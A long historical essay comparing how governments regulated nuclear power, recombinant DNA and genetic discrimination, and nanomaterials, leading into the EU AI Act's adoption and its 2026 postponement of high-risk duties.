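Anderson's staff had considered splitting the AEC after the Fermi dispute in 1956 but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a separate regulator could find enough qualified people. Congress did not split the agency until 1974. By then critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, but some of the urgency came from politicians who wanted more reactors sooner. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. The Energy Reorganization Act gave promotion to a new energy research agency and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, twenty years after the first safety law.

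### Forecasts and what companies built

In 1962 the AEC predicted that nuclear plants might provide up to half of the country's generating capacity by 2000. The forecast looked reasonable for a while, because orders during the boom of 1966 and 1967 exceeded what one General Electric official called "even the most optimistic estimates". The actual share in 2000 was about 12 per cent. According to the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), 133 of the reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation.

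In that order, President Trump blames the NRC for the shortfall, but the history only partly supports this. The average wait for a construction permit did rise, from about one year in 1965 to more than eighteen months in 1970. But utilities placed their last orders in 1978, the year before about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the NRC still granted full-power licences to more than forty reactors in the nine years after August 1980. Licence refusals would therefore not explain why utilities had stopped ordering new plants.

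### The 2025 orders and AI's demand for power

Trump signed four orders on nuclear power on 23 May 2025, and they differ in how far they rely on AI.

- The order on the NRC sets a limit of eighteen months for a decision on a new reactor and a goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It requires the NRC to weigh the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security alongside safety. AI appears once, next to quantum computing, as an industry that needs a lot of energy.
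- *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* relies on AI most. It provides for reactors on Department of Energy sites to power "AI infrastructure" and begins the process of designating some AI data centres as critical defence facilities.
- *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* lists data centres among several users of new reactors, including desalination plants and petrochemical factories, and does not name AI.
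- *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* opens with "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence".

AI's demand for power is therefore a main argument for building reactors on government land, but a minor one for changing the rules for reactors elsewhere. The first three orders contain no estimate of how much electricity AI will need. Trump's case against the NRC rests mostly on older complaints about slow and overcautious licensing, and Congress had already told the agency in 2024 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

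The orders have had quick effects. Four test reactors had sustained a chain reaction by the deadline of 4 July 2026, one more than the target, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump's Directive* (2026). In October the NRC finalised a rule to complete most contested licensing hearings, which often used to take years, in about one year. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026) reports that the hearings will now run alongside the staff's technical review instead of after it.

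The NRC is also narrowing the work of the ACRS, the panel that objected to the Fermi reactor. Under a rule announced in November 2026, the panel will concentrate on important safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). A design as unfamiliar as the Fermi breeder would presumably still get a full review. It is less clear that the large plants of 1966 would, because they were enlarged versions of designs that engineers thought they understood, and the danger to the containment was discovered only during their reviews. The new rule also covers emerging safety issues, but the panel can take one up only after someone notices it.

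## Why did genetics get one law early and another not at all?

In 1977 most people in Washington expected Congress to regulate recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, because some of the biologists who worked on it had warned that it might create dangerous microbes, but Congress passed no law. In 2008 it banned employers and health insurers from discriminating against people because of their genes, although researchers had documented very few cases. Scientists fought the strictest of the 1977 bills and campaigned for the discrimination law, and each time they pointed to the medical benefits that genetics would bring.

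### A pause that scientists chose

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus, SV40, causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. He later described the field as being in a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg's group dropped the experiment, but by 1973 other Californian researchers had put foreign genes into bacteria and had the bacteria copy them.

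In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking their colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria resistance to drugs that could previously kill them. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. The danger was a conjecture, since no such microbe had harmed anyone. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* reports no known violation of the pause.

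About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the paused research. They sorted experiments by how dangerous they might be and set precautions for each level, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They had little data on the risks, and the experiments they restricted were the ones most likely to provide it. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told them that the public would insist on having a say and described how courts might hold them liable for an accident. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement of their own. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter.

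Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private". He proposed a national commission to study such breakthroughs. The Senate passed his bill in May 1976, but the House did not.

### Rules for some laboratories

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, immediately adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. The environmental law that had caused trouble for the Atomic Energy Commission arguably required him to study the guidelines' effects first. Fredrickson explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he went ahead because scientists were losing patience with the voluntary agreement and critics in several towns were threatening to seek local rules or bans.

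The guidelines bound only research that NIH paid for, according to Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress. Other federal agencies agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded. A company spending its own money could legally ignore them, though most companies chose to comply. NIH's main way to punish a researcher was to withhold grants, as it did to Martin Cline, a Californian doctor who put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without permission. The same threat would have meant little to a firm with no grants to lose.

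Some local governments went further. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, halted the riskier experiments for several months, then let them resume in February 1977 under slightly stricter rules than NIH's. The city's rules also applied to private firms. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of biotechnology around Boston, describes how Biogen had to answer to city officials in 1982 after a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink.

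### A law that seemed certain

The gap between public and private laboratories was a strong argument for a federal law. Time's *Doomsday* (1977) referred to "impending federal legislation" that would cover everyone, including industry. On 7 March that year, protesters at the National Academy of Sciences sang "We shall not be cloned". By then, Cook-Deegan writes, people assumed a bill would pass and argued only about its contents.

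The number of bills depends on who is counting. Fredrickson gives 12 for the Congress of 1977 and 1978. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, give 14 distinct bills, although their own table has 16 entries, one of them a resolution. The proposals ranged widely:

- Some of the bills would have stopped all the research until someone had assessed the risks.
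- Others would have required licences for laboratories or researchers, with fines from $1,000 to $50,000. One bill threatened offenders with a year in prison.
- Several would have set up a commission to study the subject, either alone or alongside the new controls.

Kennedy's bill, S. 1217, alarmed biologists the most. It would have created a national commission of eleven members, six of them non-biologists, to set safety standards and license laboratories, with 50 federal inspectors and a first-year cost of $3.6 million. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, a news story from August 1977, that the Senate committee wanted an independent body because NIH paid for much of the research it would be policing. Congress had split the Atomic Energy Commission three years earlier over a similar conflict.

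A House bill of early 1978, H.R. 11192, was much milder. It would have applied the existing NIH guidelines to every laboratory for two years, with a civil fine of $5,000. Both bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A 1980 bill would have required laboratories not covered by the guidelines only to notify the government of their work, and it also failed.

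### Why the bills died

Scientists' estimates of the risk fell while Congress was still drafting legislation. In June 1977, participants at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed the evidence on K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, and concluded that researchers were unlikely to accidentally turn it into a germ that could cause an epidemic. Fredrickson admits that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines should have consulted specialists in infection earlier. The journalist Walter Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that the legislation was advancing just as many of the people who had raised the alarm decided the work was safe.

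This made a law seem less urgent, but it did not settle whether private laboratories should follow the same rules as public ones. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper for the House subcommittee that drafted the milder bill, reports that the subcommittees, the White House, NIH and most scientists agreed that they should. Zimmerman blames the failure of the earlier bills on a flood of amendments about procedure and on scientists who misunderstood administrative law. He supported the milder bill, so he had reason to play down the substantive objections to the earlier ones. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) attributes the failure in the House partly to animosity between the chairs of the committee and the subcommittee.

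Scientists lobbied intensely, and the timing fits the change in Congress well. In February 1977 NIH officials invited leading scientists to read parts of the proposed bills, including the penalties, and Fredrickson recalls that their indifference soon vanished. By the summer more than two dozen scientific societies had agreed on common principles for a law. In June, 137 delegates at a scientific conference signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to the bill. New York Governor Hugh Carey vetoed a restrictive state bill after biologists lobbied him. Kennedy postponed action on his bill in September.

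But that spring many biologists had asked Congress for uniform national rules, because they feared a patchwork of local ones. Harvard's lobbyists wanted preemption, a national rule that overrides state and local law, and The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the university withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened that provision. Once Cambridge had let the research resume, universities had less to gain from federal protection and still had reason to fear the inspectors and fines.

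Promised products probably helped too, but it is harder to say how much. Stanford had filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, before the Asilomar meeting, and Herbert Boyer, one of its inventors, co-founded Genentech in 1976. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how commercial interests increasingly influenced gene cloning. By the late 1970s, in Yi's account, complaints about how regulation and university patents affected scientific competition and laboratory life increasingly overshadowed worries about safety. The most discussed product was human insulin made by bacteria, which would replace the insulin that diabetics got from pigs and cattle. Critics told the House that pig insulin already suited most patients and that there were simpler ways to get more of it (U.S. House of Representatives, *Science Policy Implications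 of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research*, 1977).

Spivak and colleagues suggest that the technique's tangible benefits may have outweighed the ethical concerns, citing the production of human insulin in 1978. Genentech announced that result in September 1978, a year after Kennedy had put off his bill and months after the House committees had finished work on theirs. The achievement itself came too late to explain why the bills failed. But the expectation of it could have had an effect earlier, especially after scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, announced in May 1977 that they had cloned the rat insulin gene.

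In the rat experiment, the researchers first cloned the gene in a plasmid that the NIH director had not yet certified as safe, then destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. *Science* revealed this in September 1977, and senators held hearings in November. The case for a law did not revive, even though scientists racing for a valuable product had broken voluntary rules.

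Without a statute, NIH could loosen its rules as the evidence improved, but the 1976 guidelines had no procedure for revision and barely changed until January 1979. By July 1981 NIH had exempted experiments with K-12, which made up about 80 per cent of the total. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH advisory committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the caution delayed research by two or three years at most, and accepts that the work turned out to pose no unique dangers. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made in bacteria, fulfilling the promise that had weighed against the bills.

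Something similar happened in West Germany, where the research minister sought a federal law on genetic engineering from 1978. The attempt failed in 1980 because research organisations resisted it, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a comparison of the two countries.

### The promise of genomic medicine

*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how Watson spent the late 1970s campaigning against any law on recombinant DNA. A decade later he led the American part of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the whole of human DNA, which began in 1990. He set aside about 3 per cent of its budget to study ethical and social consequences. In *Science* in 1990, he called for state and federal laws, if necessary, to stop employers, insurers and governments from misusing people's genetic information.

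His successor, Francis Collins, predicted when the project would bring medical benefits. In a lecture published in 1999, Collins imagined a young man in 2010 who takes a set of genetic tests, learns his risks of heart disease and several cancers, and changes his habits accordingly. In 2001 Collins and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted tests for up to a dozen common conditions by 2010, and drugs designed from genetic knowledge for diabetes and high blood pressure by 2020. When scientists presented a first draft of the genome in June 2000, President Clinton said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases".

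This kind of medicine needed healthy people to take tests and give their DNA to researchers, and many were afraid to. In NIH studies, nearly a third of the people offered a test for inherited breast cancer risk refused it, citing worries about privacy and health insurance. Americans often got insurance through an employer or bought it from a company that could charge sick people more, so someone with a bad result might lose their job or their means of paying for treatment. Collins repeatedly urged Congress to pass a law, arguing that without one, people would not benefit from the research they were paying for.

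### A law against something that had rarely happened

In 1995 Louise Slaughter, a Democratic member of the House, introduced the first of the bills that led to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act. The evidence of harm was thin and remained so. In 1992 Paul Billings and colleagues had collected 41 incidents of possible discrimination by appealing for examples, a method that could show the problem existed but not how common it was. In 2000 Mark Hall and Stephen Rich published a study of seven states, some with laws against genetic discrimination by health insurers and some without. They found almost no well-documented cases of insurers asking for or using the test results of healthy people, even where it was legal.

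Employers provided the clearest examples of genetic discrimination. In 2001 the federal agency that enforces employment law sued the Burlington Northern Santa Fe railway under an existing disability law for secretly testing workers with wrist injuries for a rare genetic condition. The company later settled for $2.2 million. Business groups that opposed the new bill could therefore argue that the problem was rare and that the law already covered it.

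Congress gave its reasons in the act's opening findings. They mention forced sterilisation, the sickle-cell screening of the 1970s and one recent court case about an employer's secret testing. They also say that a national standard would allay the public's "concerns about the potential for discrimination" and so let people benefit from genetic testing, research and new treatments. That would justify the law even if discrimination was rare, because fear alone could keep people from taking the tests.

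The Senate passed the act 95 to 0 and the House 414 to 1. President George W. Bush signed it in May 2008, 13 years after Slaughter's first bill. Kennedy, whose laboratory bill had failed 30 years earlier, called the act the "first civil rights bill of the new century of the life sciences". The health insurance rules took effect in May 2009 and the employment rules that November.

The act covers predictions of illness but not illness itself. A health insurer may not raise a healthy woman's premium because a genetic test shows a high risk of breast cancer, but the act does not protect her once she has the disease. It also does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, where a prediction of early death or lasting illness matters most to the insurer.

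### The British moratorium

In Britain, where the National Health Service treats people whatever their genes, the argument was mainly about life insurance. Insurers feared that people who knew they had a dangerous gene would buy large policies, and that everyone else would pay for them. In October 2000 a government committee approved insurers' use of one test, for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. A few months later the insurer Norwich Union admitted using results from tests that the committee had not approved.

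The government's advisers, the Human Genetics Commission, recommended in May 2001 that insurers stop using nearly all such results for at least three years. They wanted time to consider permanent rules and gather evidence that did not yet exist. In October 2001 the government and the Association of British Insurers agreed on a five-year moratorium. Insurers could still ask for approved test results for life policies above £500,000, and for critical illness and income protection policies above lower limits. The test for Huntington's disease remained the only approved one, so the exception affected very few people.

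British ministers acted seven years before Congress, and without a statute. The moratorium was a voluntary agreement, and ministers kept legislation in reserve in case insurers broke it. The government and the insurers renewed it several times and replaced it in 2018 with a similar open-ended code. Congress had also treated a voluntary scheme for recombinant DNA as a reason not to legislate. But British insurers had a single trade association that ministers could bargain with, and the American companies did not.

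Evidence about actual discrimination in Britain was mixed. In a survey of support groups for genetic disorders, published in 1998, about a third of respondents reported trouble getting life insurance, compared with about 5 per cent of the general public. Some of them carried no extra risk, which suggests that insurers misunderstood genetics rather than followed a deliberate policy. In 2013, Yann Joly, a legal scholar at McGill University, and colleagues reviewed 33 studies from several countries and found convincing evidence of a systematic problem in life insurance only for Huntington's disease.

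### What became of the promise

The tests arrived roughly on schedule, and by 2007 companies were selling them for many common conditions directly to customers. But the tests did not predict much. In 2010 Nina Paynter and colleagues scored about 19,000 American women on 101 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease, and compared the scores with what happened to the women over about 12 years. After the researchers allowed for ordinary risk factors, the score did not improve the prediction, and asking about family history was more useful.

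Collins conceded the same year, in *Nature*, that the project had not yet directly affected the health care of most people. He argued that people usually overestimate what a new technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Genetics has since become important in diagnosing rare diseases and choosing some cancer treatments. Michael Joyner and Nigel Paneth, two medical researchers, argued in 2019 that the broader promise to transform the prevention and treatment of common diseases was still unmet, and that spending on it had crowded out other work. Most of what was promised was late by the dates Collins gave.

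Employment complaints under the 2008 act have numbered at most a few hundred a year, out of the tens of thousands that the federal agency receives. This may mean that the act deters discrimination, or that there was never much to deter. One of the first cases to reach a jury, in 2015, involved a Georgia warehouse company that had taken cheek swabs from two workers to find out who was defecating on the premises, not to test for disease. The act has probably reassured people less than its supporters hoped, since surveys have repeatedly found that most Americans have never heard of it.

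### Whose conduct the law would change

Supporters of recombinant DNA and of genomic medicine both promised cures, so that promise alone can't explain why the two groups of scientists wanted opposite things from Congress. In 1977 biologists could clone genes without the public's cooperation, as long as they kept their grants and their city council let them work. A law could only slow the arrival of insulin. Collins needed millions of volunteers, and a law could help recruit them.

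A simpler explanation is that any group is likely to prefer a law that binds somebody else. The 1977 bills would have sent inspectors into the scientists' own laboratories, while the 2008 act put duties on insurers and employers. The universities' behaviour in 1977 supports this explanation, because they favoured a federal law for as long as its main effect was to restrain local councils. With only two cases, the two explanations are hard to separate, since the promoters needed the public's help only in the case where the law would bind other people.

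Lower estimates of danger also affected the two bills differently. In 1977 the argument for a law rested on the danger of a microbe that scientists could test, so evidence that K-12 was harmless undermined it. Hall and Rich's evidence that insurers were not using genetic tests weakened the case for the discrimination bill much less, because that case rested on people's fears, which may persist whatever studies find.

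The promise of genetics explains what Congress wanted from the 2008 act better than it explains the date. The Senate had already passed a version 95 to 0 in 2003, when Clinton's speech was still recent, and another 98 to 0 in 2005. The House leadership, which was closer to the employers opposing the bill, did not bring either to a vote. The bill advanced after the Democrats won control of the House in the 2006 elections, and even then one senator, Tom Coburn, held it up for months over the details. By 2008 the dates given in the first forecasts were close, and genetic tests still predicted too little for most insurers to want them.

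## Why did nanotechnology get funding at once and binding rules years later?

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials and devices with parts about 1 to 100 nanometres across (a human hair is at least 80,000 nanometres wide). At that size, a familiar substance may become stronger, lighter or more reactive, which can make it more useful and more dangerous.

President Clinton proposed a national nanotechnology programme in January 2000, and Congress had funded it by the end of the year. The first federal environmental rule for nanoscale materials came in 2017, and it only required companies to report information. The EU passed rules for nanomaterials in cosmetics in 2009 but did not adapt its main chemicals law to them until 2018. Governments could justify research money with a broad promise, but to write a rule they needed a definition of what it covered and some evidence of harm,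 and they were slow to get either.

### Assemblers and grey goo

The American engineer Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would position atoms one by one and build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Because assemblers could copy themselves, a few could soon make goods at hardly any cost. For the same reason, assemblers that escaped and fed on plants and animals might multiply until they had consumed the living world. People came to call this outcome "grey goo".

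In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the warning to a wider public with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, while genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics mostly require knowledge, and their products may be able to reproduce. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous research.

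Many chemists thought assemblers were impossible. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, objected in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to work among single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler answered that the design did not need such fingers, because enzymes already build molecules without them. Newspapers had been using the phrase "grey goo" for years by 2004, when Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, argued that an accidental grey goo was very unlikely because molecular factories would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves.

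### The trillion-dollar forecast

The best-known promise came from the officials who ran the research funding. Mihail Roco of the National Science Foundation (NSF), who led the American programme, edited a report with William Bainbridge that the NSF published in March 2001. It predicted that nanotechnology would affect about $1 trillion worth of products a year within 10 to 15 years. According to *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, the estimate used information from industry. The same article gives a forecast of two million nanotechnology workers, which is the trillion dollars divided by an assumed output of $500,000 per worker. The second figure therefore added no new evidence about nanotechnology, although politicians could quote it as a separate finding.

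Other forecasts were higher. Nanowerk (2007), a nanotechnology news site, reported a record forecast of $2.95 trillion by 2015 and blamed "a highly inflationary data collection and compilation methodology". The totals are inflated because they cover products described with words such as "affected", so they can include the full price of a telephone that contains a chip with nanoscale parts.

Whether the forecast came true depends on which products are counted. By the broad count, the market was worth about $250 billion in 2009, and the consultancy Lux Research, with NSF support, put it above $1 trillion in 2013, two years early. A market report described by Nanowerk (2010) counted only nanomaterials, tools and devices, and forecast $26 billion for 2015. The officials' forecast was right by the broad count they used, but that count made it fairly easy to meet. Chipmakers were already shrinking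 the parts of ordinary chips below 100 nanometres in the early 2000s, which would have brought much of the electronics industry into the total without any revolution in manufacturing.

Opponents of nanotechnology also used the forecast, which helped them show how much was at stake. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, repeated in *The Big Down* (2003) that the market would exceed $1 trillion by 2015, and added that by then the world would be "faced with bionic organisms".

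### Money without a definition

Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative more than a year before the NSF published its trillion-dollar forecast, so the forecast cannot explain why the programme started. In a speech at the California Institute of Technology, he imagined materials ten times as strong as steel at a fraction of its weight, and tests that would find tumours only a few cells in size. He said some of these goals might take twenty years or more, and gave that as the reason for the government to pay, which supported spending about $500 million straight away.

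Supporters of the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act quoted the forecast when Congress debated the bill. President George W. Bush signed the act in December 2003. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years and put no safety duties on companies. It called for a study of "responsible development", whose listed topics included self-replicating machines, their release into nature, the enhancement of human intelligence and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. The list did not mention the risk of illness among workers who breathed in nanoparticles.

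Officials could approve this spending without saying exactly what nanotechnology was. Borup and Konrad point out that the name covered existing work in physics, chemistry and biochemistry. Such a broad name let many parts of the government join the programme, and Roco (2007), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative*, counted 25 participating departments and agencies. Borup and Konrad also noted in 2004 that risks had so far played a minor part in expectations about nanotechnology.

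### The moratorium that Britain rejected

The ETC Group's demands were more practical than its forecast. It called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials until governments could judge their safety. Its main concern was that tiny particles might enter living cells, and companies were already putting such particles into sunscreens.

In April 2003 British newspapers reported that the Prince of Wales was worried about grey goo, a phrase he later denied using. In June the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), found no sign that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. It drew attention to nanoparticles, which it called a small area of the field that urgently needed research.

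The two academies rejected a moratorium and recommended specific rules instead. They advised regulators to treat the nanoparticle form of a familiar chemical as a new substance, which would trigger fresh safety tests. They also recommended that manufacturers name nanoparticles in ingredient lists and that factories treat them as hazardous until shown otherwise. By July 2004, European governments had authoritative advice that separated the speculative danger from the ordinary one. The EU's new chemicals law, REACH, was adopted in December 2006 and did not mention nanomaterials.

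### Twenty-nine volunteers

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lacked the information to write rules, so it asked companies to provide it voluntarily. The agency held its first public meeting on the voluntary scheme in June 2005 and launched it as the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program on 28 January 2008. It contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the scheme at over 30 meetings.

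The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) states that 16 companies and associations had sent information by the July 2008 deadline, and 29 had done so by 8 December, covering 123 materials. Only four companies had agreed to help develop new test data. Very few submissions contained toxicity studies, and many companies marked details as confidential. The EPA estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanoscale materials probably on the market had gone unreported. That figure is rough, since the agency built its list of products from two databases that relied on suppliers' own descriptions. A similar British scheme had received 11 submissions in over two years.

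At that stage the EPA still called its scheme successful, but admitted that most companies seemed unwilling to test their materials voluntarily. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* cited the same numbers as proof of failure. Either way, voluntary reporting took up time, and the EPA proposed a compulsory rule only in April 2015 and published it on 12 January 2017. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017), a law firm's briefing, describes it as the first federal environmental regulation to impose reporting duties specifically for nanoscale materials. The rule required one report from each company, on information the company already had.

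France got far more reports than the United States by making reporting mandatory. From January 2013 it required companies to declare nanoscale substances in quantities of 100 grams or more a year, and it received more than 3,000 declarations in the first year. The comparison with the American figures is inexact because some declarations covered the same substance as it passed from one company to the next.

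### Europe's argument over existing law

The European Commission's *Regulatory Aspects of Nanomaterials* (2008) set out the case against new legislation. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, covered every chemical substance, so it covered nanomaterials without naming them. Employers already had to assess risks to workers, and medicines and food additives already needed approval. The Commission concluded that existing law covered the risks "to a large extent" and that the difficulty was applying it, because scientists lacked suitable tests.

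The European Parliament rejected this conclusion in April 2009. According to its summary of the resolution, *Regulatory aspects of nanomaterials*, members doubted that a law could address risks when nobody had the data or methods to assess them. They asked the Commission to review all relevant laws within two years and to produce a science-based definition of nanomaterials. The Commission agreed to do both in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament resolution on regulatory aspects of nanomaterials* (2009).

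Meanwhile, the EU was already rewriting its cosmetics law and added nanomaterials to it. The new regulation, adopted in November 2009, requires companies to notify the Commission before they sell most cosmetics containing nanomaterials, and to print the word "nano" in brackets after the ingredient's name. These duties applied from 11 July 2013.

The chemicals law took much longer. In February 2012, the Commission found only seven REACH registrations with "nanomaterial" marked as the form of the substance. Companies could leave that field blank, and many registrations for chemicals known to have nanoscale forms did not make clear which forms they covered. The European Commission's *Second Regulatory Review on Nanomaterials* (2012) reported this, but the Commission took six more years to change the law. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881*, adopted on 3 December 2018, requires companies to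 describe each nanoscale form of a chemical, or each group of similar forms, and to show that its uses are safe. It applied from 1 January 2020, more than fifteen years after the academies' report.

### Did grey goo crowd out toxicology?

One explanation for the delay is that talk of spectacular futures drew attention away from ordinary toxicity, much as critics now say that talk of distant AI dangers distracts from present harms. The study topics in the 2003 act fit this explanation well, and so does the spending. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, estimated that in 2006 the US government spent about $13 million on research highly relevant to nanotechnology's risks, out of a total nanotechnology budget of more than $1.3 billion. A member of the British working group complained in Physics World that hardly a week passed without a scare story or a breakthrough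 announcement.

But the fear of grey goo may also have brought ordinary toxicity to ministers' attention sooner. Sainsbury commissioned the British inquiry while newspapers were covering grey goo heavily, and the inquiry dismissed that fear and recommended rules for nanoparticles. After its report came out in July 2004, officials who read it were unlikely to confuse the two risks. Distraction by grey goo might explain some of the delay before then, and the low early spending on safety research, but it cannot explain why the Commission took from 2012 to 2018 to amend technical annexes to a chemicals law.

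### Drawing a line at 100 nanometres

Disagreement over a legal definition better explains those later years. According to the Parliament's resolution, people disagreed about whether the size should be "between 1 and 100 nm" or "in the order of 100 nm or less", and whether a material also had to have new properties to count.

Real powders make the problem worse because they contain particles of many sizes. A particle 1,000 nanometres across has the same volume as 1,000 particles of 100 nanometres each. A powder with one large particle for every 1,000 small ones is therefore half nanomaterial by weight, but 99.9 per cent nanomaterial by number. In October 2011 the Commission recommended classifying a material as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measured between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. It allowed a lower share where there were special concerns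 about health, safety, the environment or competitiveness. The Commission reviewed this definition repeatedly and revised it in 2022.

Nanomaterials were hard to regulate in the United States because the EPA classified chemicals by molecular identity, not particle size. In 2008 the agency confirmed that a nanoscale form of a chemical already on its list was not a new chemical if its molecules were the same. Carbon nanotubes counted as new because their atoms are arranged differently from those in graphite, so makers had to notify the agency before producing them. Nanoscale titanium dioxide generally did not count as new, even if it behaved differently in the lungs.

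Even so, a legislature could act before anyone had settled the definition. The 2009 cosmetics regulation used a provisional one, limited to intentionally made materials that were insoluble or persistent, and instructed the Commission to update it as science advanced. France also wrote its own. EU lawmakers could have done the same in REACH, but they had only finished that law in 2006, after years of bargaining, and few would have wanted to reopen it, whereas the cosmetics law was already under revision.

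### Was it safe to wait?

The delay did little harm if existing law dealt with most of the danger, and there is decent evidence that it did. The EU's scientific advisers concluded in 2009 that some nanomaterials are toxic and some are not, as with other chemicals, and that the published data did not support the idea that smaller particles are always more toxic. Most of the 11 million tonnes of nanomaterials sold each year consisted of carbon black and amorphous silica, which industry had used for decades. In the United States, the EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* reports more than 160 notices for new nanoscale chemicals since 2005. The agency responded to many of them with binding requirements on use, protective equipment or releases into the environment.

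Ordinary product law could also work quickly. In 2006 about 100 Germans reported breathing trouble after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and the seller withdrew it within days. Government scientists then found that the spray contained no nanoparticles, so a special nanotechnology law would not have covered it.

The argument's weakness is that a law can cover a material without anyone checking it. REACH applied to nanomaterials from the beginning, but registrations often did not show whether a company had tested the nanoscale form. American reviews covered new chemicals such as nanotubes but missed many nanoscale versions of old ones. There was also evidence of danger by 2008, when researchers led by Craig Poland at the University of Edinburgh injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice and saw the kind of inflammation that asbestos fibres cause. The experiment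 showed that a particle's shape could matter as much as its chemistry, though not that workers would inhale enough nanotubes to become ill.

Titanium dioxide, a white colouring in sweets and sauces that contains some nanoscale particles, makes waiting harder to defend. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority said it could not rule out that the additive damages DNA, and the EU banned it from food the next year. The EU could do this under food law, without a general nanotechnology act, but by then Europeans had been eating the additive for decades. Nobody has shown that it made them ill. Diseases caused by asbestos can take thirty years or more to appear, so the lack of known victims among people who worked with nanotubes in the 2000s is only modestly reassuring.

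## Why did the European Union legislate first and then postpone?

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. The European Commission's guide *AI Act* calls it the first comprehensive law on AI in the world. In July 2026, days before the Act's duties on high-risk AI systems were due to begin, the EU postponed most of them by sixteen months. It had written the rules before the technical standards that companies needed to follow them, and those standards came late. With nanomaterials, the EU had waited years for an agreed definition before changing its main chemicals law.

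### From hiring software to general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use and would ban a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour. Providers would have to meet strict requirements before selling "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides on loans, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. Most other systems would be subject to light requirements or none.

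The EU's case for legislating did not depend on AI becoming much more capable. Von der Leyen later recalled that officials around 2020 still thought human-like reasoning was decades away. The Commission's main example of harm is a person who loses a job or a public benefit because of a decision that nobody can explain, and software already on sale in 2021 could cause that.

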